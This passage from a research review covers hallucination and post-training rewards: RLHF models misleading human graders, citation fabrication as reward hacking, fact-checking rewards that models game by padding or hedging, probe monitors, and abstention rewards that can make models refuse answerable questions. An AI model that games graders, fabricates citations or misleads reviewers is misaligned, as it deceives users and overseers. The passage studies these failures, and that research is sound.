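This reversal doesn't isolate the effect of a better-informed grader, because both models received the passage at the same time. Another run used the newer model and the new prompts, but with the shortened passages and the reward model that couldn't see them. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the original fall in accuracy as reward rose also depended on the model or the prompts. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this run supports.

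Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. They added that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper never mentioned these choices, and that graders in the earlier work it drew on had other help, such as software that verified quotations.

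Even if both choices were deliberate, they change what the reading experiment can show. It is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a model can usually read the document it is answering questions about. It is better evidence about graders that cannot observe errors at all, because these reward models could not. Arguments trained to satisfy a reward model that lacked the passages still misled human graders who had the passages and three minutes to look. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the finding still applies to the original models, but nobody has shown that it holds for models trained on full passages.

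The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that graders found hard to read. But the reward did measure something real, and the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They ran no new training on this task. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on feedback from users. They question how strong that incentive is when developers use hired graders.

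### Invented citations

Looking up an invented citation usually exposes it, but a grader who only checks whether an answer has references will score it the same as a real one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether post-training makes invented citations more common. He publicly registered his predictions and methods before questioning the models, so that he could not fit them to the results.

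The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third asked about things for which no source existed. Naboulsi put them to twelve open-weight models (models with published parameters) from three series, two of Tülu 3 in different sizes and one of OLMo 2. Each series included a base model and versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of training. An answer counted as a fabrication if it contained at least one invented citation, so answers without citations did not count.

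On questions about obscure sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. When Naboulsi added three more models, the rate rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

These figures partly reflect how rarely base models cite anything. The table gives the share of answers that contained at least one citation, real or invented.

| Series | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
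|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

Fabrication followed a similar pattern. The odds of a fabrication were about 10 times as high as in the base models after supervised fine-tuning, and about 17 times as high after DPO and after the final stage. Most of the increase therefore came before any preference training. This fits the earlier argument that example answers can teach a model to cite sources without teaching it which sources exist. Preference training did not remove the habit and may have strengthened it, but the estimates for supervised fine-tuning and DPO are too imprecise to be sure.

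The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, fabrication rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models, largely because the base models mostly stopped citing. The two groups' changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. When the set was expanded to fifteen models, the difference was 41.5 points. The rise in the post-trained models was almost the same, but the rate in the base models hardly fell. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the added base models, behaved like a post-trained model, with its fabrication rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7%.

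Longer answers have room for more citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. In the twelve-model comparison, fabrication in post-trained models was about 28 points higher with the citation prompt than with the length prompt.

To test whether a careless grader would encourage this behaviour, Naboulsi built a preference model that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to about 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, and nearly all of those pairs were ties, so the model was rewarding the number of citations rather than their plausibility. It was also trained on the Tülu models' answers instead of people's choices, so the result shows what a simple grader could reward, not what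 developers' reward models actually reward.

### What the citation study leaves open

Fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known sources as on obscure but real ones, and across fifteen models it rose slightly more steeply on the well-known sources. Naboulsi had predicted the steepest rise on obscure sources, which are harder to cite accurately. The twelve-model comparison had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so its null result is hard to interpret. The larger comparison had an 83% chance at the ordinary significance threshold, but only 69% at the stricter threshold he had registered. The failed prediction counts against the idea that models learned to fabricate specifically where accurate citation is difficult.

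Naboulsi also never varied the reward. His models differed in training stage, and each stage changes many things at once. Post-trained models may follow instructions more readily, and so produce two citations when asked for two, whether or not they have learned any. The prompt about length rules out length as the explanation, but not instruction-following. To separate instruction-following from the effect of a grader that doesn't check whether citations exist, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, rewarding some only for citations that exist and others for the number of citations, real or not.

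The rates are also uncertain, because another language model with web search made most of the difficult decisions about which citations were real. In a check of 150 citations, all labeled by Naboulsi alone, the model identified 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of those it called invented were invented. It also became more likely to call citations invented partway through the study. A statistical test found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the percentages.

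The size of the changes is also less certain. All the main figures above come from a corrected procedure, which Naboulsi adopted after finding that databases had wrongly confirmed some citations. Under the procedure he originally registered, the 47.8-point difference falls to 33.5 points, and the 28-point gap over the prompt for length falls to 13. The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters, and none was a closed commercial system, so the results may not apply to the assistants most people use.

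In a smaller experiment, Naboulsi tested whether the final Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters processes real and invented citations differently. He used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, and measured its success on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.95 on new statements of that kind but only 0.43 on citations, which was indistinguishable from guessing. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' probe almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers had trained a model to insert in its programs, but did little better than chance on errors from their own RLHF model.

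A probe trained on citations and tested on citations from other questions scored 0.89. A rough measure of question difficulty scored barely above chance, so the probe was probably not just picking out hard questions. Naboulsi stresses that this does not show that the model represents an invented citation as false, and he tested only one small, compressed model. But training can suppress guesses without suppressing recalled facts only if the model processes the two differently, and for citations it apparently does. The probe used the model's states over the words of the citation, so the difference may appear only once the model has started to write one. Even so, training with a grader that checked whether sources exist could use that difference to suppress invented citations.

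## What changes when the grader can check the facts?

A grader that looks up each claim can catch errors that a hurried reader misses, such as the wrong university for an obscure chemist. In several experiments, training with automatic fact-checking removed more than half of the false claims from long answers and kept most of the true ones. But some models learned to write less, or to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When an independent team repeated the training for five such methods in 2026 with smaller budgets, the resulting models were barely better than the one they started from.

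### Checking an answer claim by claim

People can check facts, but slowly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite a study in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography, and 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Training needs thousands of scores, so a program does the work:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
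2. The program searches an encyclopaedia or the web for passages about each claim.
3. A language model reads the passages and labels the claim supported or unsupported.
4. The program turns the labels into a score, usually the share of claims with support.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares three such programs. FActScore was designed for biographies. SAFE covers other subjects, rewrites vague claims so they make sense on their own, and discards irrelevant ones. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims but doesn't check whether they are relevant.

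Suppose a model writes: "Yo-Yo Ma, born in Paris in 1951, is a cellist who graduated from Harvard and has performed at the Sydney Opera House." The program might label its five claims like this:

| Claim | What the search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in Paris | A passage that agrees | Supported |
| He was born in 1951 | A passage that gives 1955 | Unsupported |
| He is a cellist | A passage that agrees | Supported |
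| He graduated from Harvard | A passage that agrees | Supported |
| He has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Nothing about it | Unsupported |

The biography scores 60%. The claim about Sydney may well be true, but it gets the same label as the wrong birth year.

In reinforcement learning, this score can serve directly as the reward. For DPO, the program scores several biographies of the same person and marks the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. If the other biography in a pair scored 40%, DPO would make this one more likely, including its wrong year. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct facts in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

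### How much the checks reduced false claims

Tian and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on such pairs. For training, they scored ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people with FActScore. They then tested the models on 59 other people. Llama 2 made 5.2 false claims per biography after supervised fine-tuning alone and 2.0 after DPO, while correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. In answers about medical conditions, false claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5.

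Tian and colleagues' best-known figure, a 58% lower error rate in biographies, compares their model with Llama-2-Chat, an assistant that Meta trained separately with RLHF. When they applied their method to Llama-2-Chat itself, the share of false claims fell by a third in biographies (from 25% to 17%) and by an eighth in medical answers (from 36% to 32%).

Hired human checkers also reviewed answers from the Llama 1 version. In biographies, they found that 42% of claims were false before DPO and 15% after it, while FActScore's rates were 33% and 8%. The improvement was real, but FActScore counted about four fifths as many errors as people did before training and only about half as many afterwards. We would expect this if training removes the easily detected errors first. In medical answers, FActScore counted more errors than people did and overstated the improvement.

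In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used fact-checking as a reward in reinforcement learning, which meant scoring new answers throughout training. The fact-checking program VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow, so they cut the time to less than five seconds. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 4,000 prompts.

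On six sets of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time. The study had no human check, and it shares a weakness with Kang's experiments because versions of the same program both provided the reward and measured the results.

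*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on a single verdict on the whole answer instead of a count of supported claims. A language model compares the answer with retrieved web passages and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction, and 1 otherwise. Training with this reward reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. The share fell to 40.6% with VeriScore as the reward, and to 53.4% with DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were false or unsupported.

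The same experiment included a grader that rated overall quality from 0 to 10 instead of checking facts. Training on its ratings raised the share of false claims to 65.4%, which shows that a reward for general quality can make long answers less accurate. The two graders used different criteria as well as different evidence, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of looking things up.

One of the largest reductions in hallucination in 2026 came on a task that needed no search. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about long records of users' behaviour. The model works from a compressed version of the records, but its grader was given the original text. Reinforcement learning lowered the share of answers with fabrications from 33.5% to 4.5% on 1,000 test questions and raised the share of fully correct answers from 56.0% to 90.0%, though omissions increased slightly.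 A separate language model scored the answers, and human evaluation showed the same trend. Preference training had made InstructGPT fabricate more often when it worked from a supplied text. The training here probably worked better because the grader checked specifically for fabrications and had the full text to check against.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues reran Meta's training method and four others, including FLAME. For Meta's method, they did about a tenth of the original training and updated only a small add-on to the model's parameters. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%.

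Amatya and colleagues then trained a copy of the same Llama model with each of the five methods and tested them on the same questions. Only two improvements on long answers were statistically significant. One came from a model that had learned to answer in a single short sentence, and the other was a gain of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results show that the gains are not easy to obtain, but they don't refute the original results. Each method was trained only once, and a longer run or a different random start might do better.

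They also cast doubt on an earlier finding about FLAME. The replication reproduced its gain in accuracy, but a judge preferred its answers to those of the conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The replication used a different judge and different reward models because the original judge had been retired and the reward models were never released. These substitutions may explain part of the gap.

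### How models exploit the score

The easiest way to raise the share of supported claims is to make fewer claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded Qwen3-4B only when every sentence in an answer had support. The share of such answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7 per answer. Scores on a checklist of the key points each question asked for also fell, from 0.46 to 0.33.

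A model can also make safer claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model they trained with VeriScore tended to make general statements that were trivially true. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges open-ended answers, its score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the model trained on whole-answer verdicts scored 53.9.

A model can also add true claims that nobody asked for. Early in Meta's experiments, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

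Meta's reward shows why this pays. For an answer with T claims, of which F have support, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW,

where W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail, the third rewards relevance and general quality, and λ and μ set their weights.

With both weights at zero, the five-claim biography of Yo-Yo Ma scores 3/6 = 0.50. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises the score to 3/4 = 0.75. Keeping them and adding seven true statements about the history of the cello raises it to 10/13 = 0.77, so padding the answer raises the score slightly more than correcting it does.

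The first two columns of numbers below give the rewards of these two versions, assuming the judge prefers the short version, but not the padded one, to the original model's answer. The other columns show the results when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained real models with each setting.

| Weights | Short version | Padded version | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
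|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The setting in the second row had the most accurate answers but the lowest win rate. It would have looked like the best model if only VeriScore results had been reported.

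The relevance term fixed most of this while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. It probably also explains much of reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO, because reinforcement learning without it won only 43.5% of comparisons. DPO reached 67.8% support but had a win rate of only 37.8%. The detail term has a larger drawback. At a weight of 0.1, it added 15 supported claims per answer compared with using relevance alone, but also 6 unsupported ones.

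However, padding can still raise the reward with a relevance term of this size. In the example, more than fourteen statements about cellos would outscore the short biography even with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. A larger relevance weight would prevent this, but the reward would then depend more on a judge that scores some answers higher for reasons other than truth.

Amatya and colleagues found that Meta's reward, even with its relevance term, rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from their retrained model. Other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, up to about 46%, so their short training run is better evidence that the reward favors irrelevant claims than that training on it produces more of them.

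Grading the whole answer with a single verdict removes the reward for padding, because extra true claims can't raise the score above 1, and any extra claim that is false fails the answer. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a five-claim answer passes 59% of the time and a thirty-claim answer passes 4% of the time.

Only the KL penalty stops the model from settling on very short answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 0.001 produced brief, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented them. Admissions of ignorance also pass the grader's check. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even ternary rewards, which score these admissions separately from correct answers, can make a model too cautious.

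Wang and colleagues tried to reward useful content more directly. Two language models drafted a checklist of key points for each question, and a third merged the drafts. When trained on the checklist alone, Qwen3-4B covered more points (0.55, up from 0.46), but it more than doubled its factual sentences to 36.0 per answer, and only 10% of its answers were fully supported. Rewarding a mixture of support, checklist coverage and relevance brought coverage to 0.50 and full support to 27%. Both results were better than the original model's, but the gain in support was less than half the 20-point gain from the strict reward.

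Repeating a true claim in different words can also raise its share of the total. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, groups claims with similar meanings and counts each group once, which should discourage repetition. It also gives more weight to claims that are central to the answer, but a digression long enough to dominate the answer could still count as central.

### Errors made by the checker

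To test VeriScore, two researchers on Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Among the claims they labelled the same way, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

VeriScore accepted roughly 35% of the claims in the original model's biographies. If the audit's rates apply there, it rejects about 98% of unsupported claims (d) but also about 40% of supported ones (m), so d − m is below 0.6. This estimate is rough because the audit mixed biographies with other answers. Training on labels with these error rates should make a model drop true statements along with false ones, especially those that are hard to confirm.

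The program is also inconsistent, with two runs on the same answer extracting identical lists of claims less than half the time. When Amatya and colleagues checked long biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points, a bigger difference than the choice of training method made. The ranking of the methods also changed.

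A grader's random mistakes mostly slow training, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with checklists for medical and scientific answers. A weaker checker agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time. When it supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger checker, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, reduced the problem, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the model's newly earned credit.

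### Critics for human graders

A developer can keep human graders and give them a second model, called a critic, that points out possible errors. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to human comments 63% of the time, and the critic found more bugs than paid code reviewers did.

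The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, most of it unrelated to code.

These results measure error detection and don't show how often an assistant would hallucinate after training on the improved judgements. A critic should help most when the grader can recognise an error once the critic points it out, as with an invented detail in a summary. If the critic disputes the university named in a chemist's biography, the grader still needs a source to decide whether the critic or the model that wrote the biography is wrong.

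### Rewards from the model's internal states

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes, the kind of classifier that Naboulsi tried on citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled claims in Gemma 3 12B's answers, and the probes were trained to predict those labels from Gemma's internal states. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retraction or correction. This cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring with Gemini and web search.

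The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training couldn't earn a higher reward just by changing its own internal states. It might still find wording that the probes score too highly.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only a modest part of that came from training. About 10 percentage points came from Gemma writing fewer hallucinations in the first place, and 13 came from successful retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

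Prasad and colleagues report that the probes' confidence closely matched how often they were right. But "right" here means agreeing with Gemini, so the probes learn Gemini's mistakes too. They may also fail on kinds of error missing from their training, as Naboulsi's probe for general falsehoods did on invented citations.

A simpler method samples the model's answers to measure its consistency. Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers and scored the claim by the share that matched the most common one. DPO on these scores cut Llama 1's false claims from 12.2 to 2.9 per biography, but correct claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6. In medical answers, false claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9. A misconception that the model repeats in all 20 answers gets a perfect score, so this check works best for arbitrary facts on which the model's guesses vary.

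### Errors that fact-checking still misses

Some facts don't appear in any source the checker searches. If the reward requires support, the model loses credit for stating such a fact correctly. If the reward only penalises contradictions, as the whole-answer verdict does, a false claim about an obscure person passes whenever no document contradicts it. Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped training prompts if they found fewer than three documents for them, so their model got no direct practice on the least documented subjects. A stricter reward can teach a model to leave out claims it cannot support, but it cannot teach the model the missing facts. In Wang's experiments, almost no biography written from memory had support for every sentence, whatever the reward.

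Sources can also disagree. Suppose one chronicle puts the deaths in a medieval battle at 3,000 and another at 10,000. A checker that looks for support could accept either number as fact, depending on which passage it retrieves. A checker that looks for contradictions might reject both. The best answer explains that the chronicles differ, but a claim-by-claim reward gives it no advantage over an answer that confidently states one number, and the checker may reject it if no retrieved passage describes the disagreement.

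The checker also cannot correct errors in its own sources. If an encyclopaedia gives the wrong birth year and a dozen websites copy it, a wider search only makes the wrong year look better supported. Training then rewards the model for giving that year and penalises it for giving the right one, even if it learned the right one from a better document. The same can happen with a popular myth when pages that repeat it rank above pages that correct it.

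Finally, an answer can mislead without containing a false claim. Suppose a user asks whether a drug is worth taking, and the model replies that it halved heart attacks in a trial of 10,000 people. If total deaths in the trial rose, leaving that out misleads the user, but both claims would pass the fact check. A relevance term wouldn't help, because the answer is on topic. One of Wang's checklists could catch the omission if it listed total deaths, but language models write those checklists and might leave out the same fact.

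## Can a model be trained to say that it does not know?

Training can teach a model to abstain on many of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. In one large set of experiments, rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer cut wrong answers by 61–79% and reduced right answers by at most four per hundred questions. But under the same kind of reward, several models learned to abstain on almost every question, including questions they could answer.

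### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L. If a model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p)L

on average. This is more than the 0 for abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3 and 90% when L = 9.

When a model's best guess about a chemist's university has a 30% chance of being right, training with a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing. The reward is 1 for the right university and 0 for anything else, so guessing earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0. Under a ternary reward with L = 1, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training favours abstaining.

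Punishing errors doesn't help if abstentions receive the same punishment. If naming the right university scores 1 and any other response scores −1, the guess is still worth −0.4, but an abstention is now worth −1, so the model should guess, however small its chance of being right.

On questions exactly at the threshold, a model has L right answers for every wrong one, so abstaining on them gives up L right answers per error avoided. With L = 1, a model that followed the rule perfectly would give up at most one right answer per error avoided, and fewer on average, because most of the questions it skipped would lie below the threshold.

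Developers can also state such payoffs in the prompt, without training the model, as Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *I-CALM*. Either way, the model can follow the rule only if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

### What ordinary training does to uncertainty

Post-training often weakens the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right, but the post-trained model's confidence matched much less well. The Mistral-7B comparison described earlier showed a similar decline after DPO.

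A model's confidence can be too high and still help separate right answers from wrong ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had Qwen3-14B judge whether its own answers to trivia questions were true, and took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. When a right answer was paired at random with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence 78% of the time. But the confidences were too high. When the researchers released only answers above a confidence threshold of 65% or 85%, 36% of the released answers were wrong. Using 500 other questions to rescale the confidences lowered this to 23%, but the system then answered only 20% of the questions instead of 71%.

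Rewarding only right answers can remove abstention altogether. Gao and colleagues, who developed KARL, gave two assistants a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got 23.0% right and 44.5% wrong, and abstained on 32.5%. Afterwards it never abstained, and got 37.0% right and 63.0% wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, which had abstained on only 6% of questions, also stopped abstaining, but its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it got more questions right. This reward can therefore reduce hallucination in a model that rarely abstains but increase it in one that often does.

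Some questions have no right answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a set of mathematics problems that look ordinary but cannot be solved. Some lack a key condition or state it ambiguously. Others include a condition that conflicts with the real world, contain a question about an object the problem never mentioned, or omit the question itself. The "tax" is the tendency of models trained by reinforcement learning to invent what is missing and answer confidently. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem that defines x but not y and requires the value of x² + y. To produce a number, a model has to make up a value for y.

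Adding unanswerable questions to the training set is one way to teach a model to say that it does not know, but the results are hard to control. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *To Answer or to Abstain* with search agents, which are models that look things up in several steps before answering. When unanswerable questions made up 10% of the training set, one agent refused 6% of the test questions and got 48% right. At 30%, it refused 52% and got only 31% right. A second agent, which had first learned from worked examples of searching, refused only 2% even at 30%.

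### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the ternary reward with L = 1, so a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They trained models with group relative policy optimisation, which compares several sampled answers to the same question. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If both earn −1, both equal the group's average and the model learns nothing from them. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more likely. During training, abstentions rose in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups that also contained a right answer.

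Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two have questions that require combining several facts. The models answered from memory in one test and with retrieved documents in another, and a language model graded the answers. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. The table shows averages across the four benchmarks.

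| Model and test | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors per attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| | Ternary | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Llama, with documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| | Ternary | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |
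| Qwen, from memory | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| | Ternary | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Qwen, with documents | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% | 55% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 51% |
| | Ternary | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 28% |

The ternary reward reduced wrong answers by 61–79% as a share of all questions and by 36–50% as a share of attempted questions. Both reductions are large, but two in five of the answers given from memory were still wrong.

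In the paper's headline result, Llama's rate of wrong answers on CRAG with documents fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. The final rate was 18.2% and 20.2% when two other language models judged the answers, so the result doesn't depend much on the judge.

The models seem to have learned which questions to skip, as well as to skip more. In the tests from memory, Llama abstained on 46.6% of questions after R-Tuning, which uses "I don't know" as an example answer, and on a similar 48.5% after ternary training. But the R-Tuning model got only 19.9% right and 33.5% wrong. Of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary model abstained on 84.5%, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all incorrectly.

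Some of the improvement came from more correct answers. On CRAG questions that offer two candidates, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", Llama's wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Its correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and a for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right is above (1 + a)/2. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents.

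| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the reward was raised from −0.5 to 0, the model lost about one right answer for every seven errors it avoided. When it was raised again to 0.5, the model lost 1.7 right answers per error avoided. The second ratio is about what the theory predicts, since answers with a 50–75% chance of being right include one to three right answers for each wrong one. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

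### Scoring the model's stated confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can always answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score both parts. Let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward, in the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) slightly simplified, is

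c − (q − c)².

The squared term is called the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when the reported confidence q equals p. The average reward is then p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.3, the average reward is 0.09 if the model reports 30% and −0.4 if it reports 100%.

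The ternary reward with L = 1 is a special case in which the model can only state a confidence of 0 or 1. A confidence of 1 earns 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a confidence of 0 earns 0 either way. If the model can also state values in between, the developer can decide after training how confident it must be for an answer to be shown. The same model could show answers with confidence above 50% in a quiz game and only those above 90% in a pharmacy.

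Some penalties that encourage a model to report its confidence honestly can also encourage it to give wrong answers. A logarithmic penalty subtracts −ln q from the reward for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p = 0.3 of being right, reporting that confidence honestly gives an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gives 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy prediction task that included an option known to be invalid. With the logarithmic penalty, the model chose the invalid option with zero confidence nearly every time, and had a calibration error of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%. With the Brier penalty, its calibration error was 0.02 and its accuracy was 34.4%.

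The Brier penalty also needs a reward for correctness alongside it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty alone would reward a model for getting hard questions wrong on purpose, because the model can predict a certain failure more accurately than the outcome of a question it has a 30% chance of getting right. Giving correctness the same weight as the penalty, as Damani and colleagues do, removes this incentive but leaves little reward for improving on the hardest questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 1% adds only 0.0001 to the expected reward. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a larger weight for correctness.

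The researchers tested a weight of 2 on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its confidence was high enough to release an answer on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they used a probe to read the confidence from the model's internal states, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have stated its confidence equally well in words.

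### How a model learns to abstain on everything

A model that always abstains earns 0 under the ternary reward. If it would earn less than 0 by answering everything, always abstaining is an improvement, though abstaining selectively would be better.

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups of sampled answers that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. Suppose a group has six wrong answers, which earn −1 each, and two abstentions, which earn 0. Each abstention has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. The advantages would be the same if an abstention earned −0.99, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. In such groups, lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't reduce its advantage, as long as a wrong answer earns even less.

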